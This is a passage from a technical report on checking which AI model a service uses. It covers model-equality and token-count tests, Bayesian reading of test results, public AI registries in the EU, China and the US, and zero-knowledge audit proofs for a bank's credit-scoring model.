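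With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected altered versions of a model, such as quantised or watermarked ones, with a median probability of 77.4%. It almost always detected swaps between different models, except within the Llama family, where the probability of detection was about 75% for some pairs. It also found that 11 of 31 commercial Llama services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

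The test needs a reference, either the weights or the vendor's own service. Zhou and colleagues point out that without one, it can only compare a service's answers with its earlier ones. However, two hospitals could use the test to compare their tools and learn that both probably use the same model. Making a fresh commitment $C$ for each customer does not prevent this.

The developer's system prompt can also mislead the test. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a system prompt made equality testing reject the correct model 67% of the time. The paper's alternative test, which looks at which of several equivalent tools a model calls, was wrong 7% of the time. It works only if the customer can supply the tools, which a finished hospital product may not allow. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that differences in the software running a model can also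 cause false results, and that for smaller models the test detected quantisation less than 20% of the time. A hospital that guessed the right model could therefore easily conclude that its guess was wrong.

A developer can also make one model's answers resemble another's, and Parikh names this as an untested risk.

### Token counts

Many services charge by the token, so they report how many tokens each request contained. Models that share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, should produce the same counts, apart from a fixed number added by hidden instructions. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) tested whether these counts reveal which models belong to the same family.

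For each of 30 texts, Chen took the difference between two services' token counts. The score is the share of texts that have the most common difference. If one service reports 12, 20 and 31 tokens for three texts and the other reports 15, 23 and 34, the difference is always 3 and the score is 1. Among the 12 pairs of services used to develop the test, every related pair scored at least 0.789 and every unrelated pair at most 0.533, so a threshold of 0.725 separated them.

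Chen then fixed the threshold and tried 12 new pairs. Only six produced enough data, because some services limited or refused requests or left out the counts. The test detected two of the four related pairs and correctly rejected both unrelated pairs. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be from 15% to 85%. The test missed one pair of Qwen 3.8 models and one pair of DeepSeek V4 models, whose counts differed by varying amounts from text to text. Models sold under one family name may have different tokenizers or hidden instructions, but the experiment could not determine the cause.

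Token counts work better for confirming a specific guess. Parikh found a service that sold Llama 4 Maverick but answered like Google's Gemma 4. It charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens on three messages, the same counts as Gemma 4, while Llama 4 Maverick's were 15, 40 and 21. A service can report false counts, and a registry's developer could leave them out of its product. But a proof of inference that starts from the input tokens would still reveal the tokenizer, because the hospital needs it to check the proof.

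### From a test result to a probability

Suppose a registry has 20 equally likely entries and the hospital has a test that names the right model 90% of the time. When it is wrong, it names each of the other 19 equally often, so each has a probability of $0.1/19$, or about 0.5%. If the test names model 7, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(7 \mid \text{named } 7) = \frac{\frac{1}{20} \cdot 0.9}{\frac{1}{20} \cdot 0.9 + 19 \cdot \frac{1}{20} \cdot \frac{0.1}{19}} = \frac{0.045}{0.050} = 0.9.$$

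One test raises the probability of model 7 from 5% to 90% and lowers the min-entropy from 4.3 bits to 0.15. If the hospital already suspected one model, giving it a 50% probability and spreading the rest evenly over the others, a test identifying that model would raise its probability to 99.4%. A test identifying a different model would raise that model's probability to 82%.

If a second test were independent and also named model 7, the probability would rise from 90% to 99.9%:

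$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 19 \cdot (0.1/19)^2} \approx 0.999.$$

But a second run of the same test is not independent evidence. It uses the same system prompt, sampling settings, reference answers and scoring rule, so whatever caused an error the first time is likely to cause it again. In an audit by Parikh, all three runs identified a service that sold Kimi K2.5 as its predecessor, Kimi K2, probably because the provider had switched off the model's reasoning. Someone who counted these as three independent results would have been almost certain of the wrong model. If all of a test's errors were of this kind, the probability would stay at 90% after a second run.

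Repeating questions reduces random variation, which can be large. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) found that other traffic on a server they ran themselves raised disagreement between repeated readings 8.4-fold. New questions help more than repeated ones, and a different method helps even more, but every method has to work through the same system prompt.

### Where hiding the entry still works

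The entry stays private from a verifier that never sees the model's output. A developer can prove to a regulator that its product runs on an audited model, and the regulator can check the proof without using the product. A company that sorts its own invoices with a model can give its insurer the same kind of proof. But if the company starts sending customers letters that the model wrote, the recipients have samples to analyse.

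Hiding the entry also works for a time in procurement, where a hospital can ask every bidder for a membership proof before trying any of the tools. The losing bidders' models stay hidden, but the winner's becomes recognisable once staff start using it. Hiding the name of a public chatbot's model achieves little from the first day, because any competitor can ask the chatbot questions and study its answers.

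A customer who recognises the model still doesn't learn which auditor issued its certificate, when, or what error rate it records, as long as the registry doesn't publish these details beside the model's name. The customer also has no copy of the weights.

The training data is partly protected. Recognising a model as a version of Llama does not reveal which records the developer used to fine-tune it. Zhou and colleagues cite a large evaluation in which attempts to tell whether a text was in a model's pre-training data did barely better than guessing. They consider fine-tuning data more exposed because it is smaller and has more duplicates. As with ZKPROV, this protection fails against a customer who already has the possible datasets.

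## The EU database and other legal registries of AI systems

A regulator that never sees a model's answers could check a membership proof without learning which model it refers to. But lawmakers have made most registries of AI systems public, so few entries can be hidden.

### What the EU database contains

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. Its Annex III lists eight sensitive areas, such as recruitment, policing and credit scoring, where a system usually counts as high-risk. *Article 49* of the Act requires the provider, meaning the company responsible for such a system, to register itself and the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. Public authorities that use a listed system must also register that use.

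The hospital's developer might not have to register. Only Annex III systems need an entry, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database, and medical devices are high-risk under a different annex.

Under the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, an entry gives the provider's name and address, the system's trade name and purpose, a short description of its data and logic, its status, and the countries where it is available. The provider also attaches the instructions for use and a declaration of conformity, its own signed statement that the system meets the Act's requirements. A certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, is included only "where applicable", which according to the FAQ means for biometric systems. Other providers prove their identity, fill in an online form and attach their own documents,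 so most entries are unaudited declarations.

The European Commission's *Article 71* requires the public part of the EU database to be machine-readable, so anyone could download it, hash the entries into a Merkle tree and check membership proofs against the root. Membership alone would show very little, because the database also holds recalled systems and systems that fall within an Annex III area but that their providers have judged not to be high-risk, which need no declaration of conformity. The circuit would therefore have to check the entry's type and status as well as its Merkle path. As in any public registry, each entry would also need a secret key tied to it. A provider might be able to put a public key and a commitment to its model in the field for an "additional unambiguous reference", but it is not obliged to.

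Hiding the entry would also defeat the purpose of the database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, calls registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, even for systems that providers consider exempt. Under a recital of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the general public should be able to search the database by keyword. Someone refused a loan could look up the bank's system and read what it is for. A proof that the system is somewhere in the database would give that person less information than the law already makes available. A public authority could not hide the entry anyway, because its own registration must include the web address of the provider's entry.

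Providers would gain little from hiding their entries anyway. The database lists systems under their trade names, and Annex VIII has no field for the underlying model. A company that builds a credit-scoring product on another firm's model can register the product without naming its supplier. The information the hospital's developer wants to protect is therefore not in the database, so no cryptography is needed to keep it out.

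### Registration since the 2026 amendments

The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the classification rules, technical requirements and main provider duties in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone Section 5, which contains the registration duty in Article 49. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* therefore describes that duty as formally applicable since 2 August 2026.

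The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act as a whole include registration among the duties for high-risk systems, and say the Annex III duties apply from 2 December 2027. A provider that registered today would therefore be declaring that its system meets requirements that do not yet bind it. The Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* page still carries the label "POC", which usually stands for proof of concept.

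Even after that date, a system can be legal without an entry. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly, although providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A buyer who insisted on a proof of membership would reject lawful older products.

### Entries the public cannot see

Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Their entries leave out the description of data and logic, the declaration of conformity and any certificate. According to the FAQ, biometrics is the only area where a certificate is required, so the entries for police biometric systems leave out the only evidence of an outside check.

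A defendant's lawyer might ask whether the face-recognition system behind an arrest is registered. If the Commission published a root over the restricted entries, with a salt in each, the police could prove that their system is among them without naming it. The proof would show only that the provider had registered the system, unless the Commission added a digest of the certificate to each leaf. The lawyer would still need the system's name to look for known faults. The Commission could also sign a statement that the system has an entry. A zero-knowledge proof improves on that only if the police want to keep the request from the Commission, and they have no obvious reason to.

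Real-world tests of unreleased systems are a better fit for these proofs. The company registers the test, and only the Commission and market surveillance authorities see the entry unless the company agrees to publish it. Before launch, a start-up could prove to an insurer that its test is registered without revealing the product. Such a proof would not conflict with the law, which already keeps the entry confidential.

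Systems that help run roads, digital infrastructure or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity go into national registers. Article 49 does not specify whether these registers are public. Operators have a stronger reason for secrecy than most companies, because an attacker who knew which system controls a water supply could study its weaknesses. An operator could prove to its insurer that its system is registered without naming it.

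### China and the United States

China requires companies to register public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The company submits a security assessment, and the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reviews it before the service goes on a public list. The regulator's first national list, published in April 2024, named each model and its company. In the accompanying notice, the regulator also told operators of finished products to display the name and registration number of the registered model they use. This is the registry where the hospital's developer would gain the most from hiding its entry, because it lists models that a regulator has reviewed. But a proof that hid the model's name from customers would break the disclosure rule.

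In the United States, Illinois has gone furthest towards requiring audits. SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law audits developers, so it doesn't produce a list of audited models. New York comes closest to a registry. The state has opened registration for large frontier developers, The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), but this also covers companies rather than individual models.

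A supplier could still use such a list to prove that its model comes from a developer with a current audit, without naming the developer. But only a handful of companies are large enough to fall under these laws, so the anonymity set would be tiny, and a few answers from the supplier's tool would probably be enough to identify the developer.

| | Audited or declared | Public | Who could gain from hiding the entry |
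|---|---|---|---|
| EU database, public part | Mostly declared | Yes | Almost nobody, since the entry doesn't name the underlying model |
| EU database, restricted part | Declared; certificates left out | No | Police and border agencies, though a signed statement would usually do |
| EU real-world tests | Declared | Only if the company agrees | Companies with unreleased products |
| China's list of generative AI services | Company's assessment, reviewed by the regulator | Yes | Makers of apps, but they must name the model |
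| Illinois's audits | Audited | Not a list of models | Suppliers that want to conceal their model's developer |

### ZKMLOps: a bank and its auditor

Where the law leaves checking to auditors, a proof could keep a model's weights secret without hiding anything the public is entitled to see. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* applies a framework called ZKMLOps to such a case. A bank must convince an auditing company that its credit-risk scores come from the model it declared and had approved. The model is proprietary, and the bank trained it on sensitive data.

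The auditor sends a request, and the bank records what it will prove and which proof system it will use. A setup step hashes the compiled circuit, the weights and the lookup tables into a digest $H(M)$. The bank then sends the auditor a verifying key and a proof that the model gave a certain score on an approved input. The public part of the statement contains $H(M)$ and the Merkle root of the approved inputs.

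If the proof passes, the auditor learns that the model behind $H(M)$ produced the score, but doesn't see the weights. The public $H(M)$ identifies the entry, which is useful to the auditor because a bank that had three approved models and could hide which one it was using could score each applicant with all three and keep the result it preferred.

The paper does not adequately explain how the proof ties $H(M)$ to the weights. A public value binds the prover only if some equation in the circuit uses it. The paper describes no equation that recomputes $H(M)$ from the weights, and the circuit could hardly recompute all of it, since the hash also covers the compiled circuit. If the bank supplies the weights as part of its secret input and nothing compares them with $H(M)$, it could present the approved model's $H(M)$ with a proof made using other weights. The circuit should hash the weights separately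 and require the result to match a public digest that the auditor recorded when it approved the model.

ZKMLOps already has most of what is needed to hide an entry, because the bank proves for each audited score that the input lies under the root of approved inputs. A secret path for the model's digest would work the same way. An investor who buys loans from the bank might accept such a proof, because the investor needs to know that an approved model scored the loans but not which one. The auditor could still see the digest.

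### How much the bank's proof covers

The approved inputs in this case are a "golden dataset" that the regulator has validated, so the proof shows only how the approved model scores those test records. The bank could score its real customers with a different model. The paper calls this problem the deployment integrity gap and cites the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars recognised an emissions test and behaved differently during it. It suggests addressing the gap with hardware attestation, signed logs of which model a server loads, or a hash chain over every score the bank gives.

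With a hash chain, the bank hashes each input and score together with the previous hash, so it cannot change an old score without changing every later hash. The auditor then picks scores at random and demands proofs for them. If 5% of the scores came from an unapproved model and the auditor checked 100, it would have a 99.4% chance ($1 - 0.95^{100}$) of catching the bank. This only works if the chain contains the scores that customers actually received, so customers would need a way to look up their own.

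A network with 7,800 weights, trained on German credit data, took 0.74 seconds to prove and 0.15 seconds to verify on a workstation with an Apple M4 Pro chip. The proof was 21 KB. Running the network without a proof takes 6.7 microseconds, about 110,000 times less than proving it. Proving only a sample of the scores reduces the average time per score, which was 5.7 milliseconds when the framework proved one score in a hundred for a smaller model.

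The figures for larger models are harder to accept. Five versions of an image classifier all took between 7.7 and 7.9 seconds, although the largest needs 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest. According to the paper, the software pads every circuit to a power of two, which made all five the same size. This padding can at most double a circuit, so either the smallest circuit was far larger than it had to be or the largest did not contain the whole calculation.

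The proof also covers a rounded version of the model, which, according to the paper, should differ from the original by up to one part in a thousand. If the bank refuses applicants who score below 600, someone who scores 600.4 in the live system could score 599.9 in the circuit. An auditor checking a refusal would need to know which score decided it.

A flawless proof covers only part of a legal audit. In the paper, the auditor also has to check where the approved inputs came from and whether the proved statement is the one the regulation requires. Radoslavov's *ZKAP*, a proposal for a "Zero-Knowledge Audit Protocol" on the Commission's Futurium forum, would turn measurable duties under the AI Act into circuits and leave concepts such as proportionality to human judgement.

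### Private checks, and whether anyone runs them

Hiding which entry matches makes more sense in checks between companies, where the public has no right to see the list. *Beyond Training* describes proposals for cloud providers to verify their customers' identities and help regulators check what runs on their machines. A cloud provider could require every customer to prove that its model is on an auditor's list. The customer might not want to name the model, particularly if the provider sells a competing one. But the provider can usually read the memory of its own machines, so the customer would also need a protected processor to keep the model secret.

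A hospital purchasing group could do something similar with bidders and keep its own private registry. The contract could state what the audit covered, how often suppliers must renew their proofs and who may open an entry after an incident. This needs no new law, but suppliers would still have to meet any duty to register or disclose.

The EU's legal texts, the Commission's database site and the Futurium proposal do not describe a working registry of AI models that accepts hidden membership proofs, and the proposal's author acknowledges that no prototype exists. ZKMLOps has published code and benchmarks but leaves trials in real companies to future work. None of the systems for credentials, audits and inference described earlier includes such a registry. A private scheme could still exist, since companies that check each other's models under contract have little reason to publicise it.
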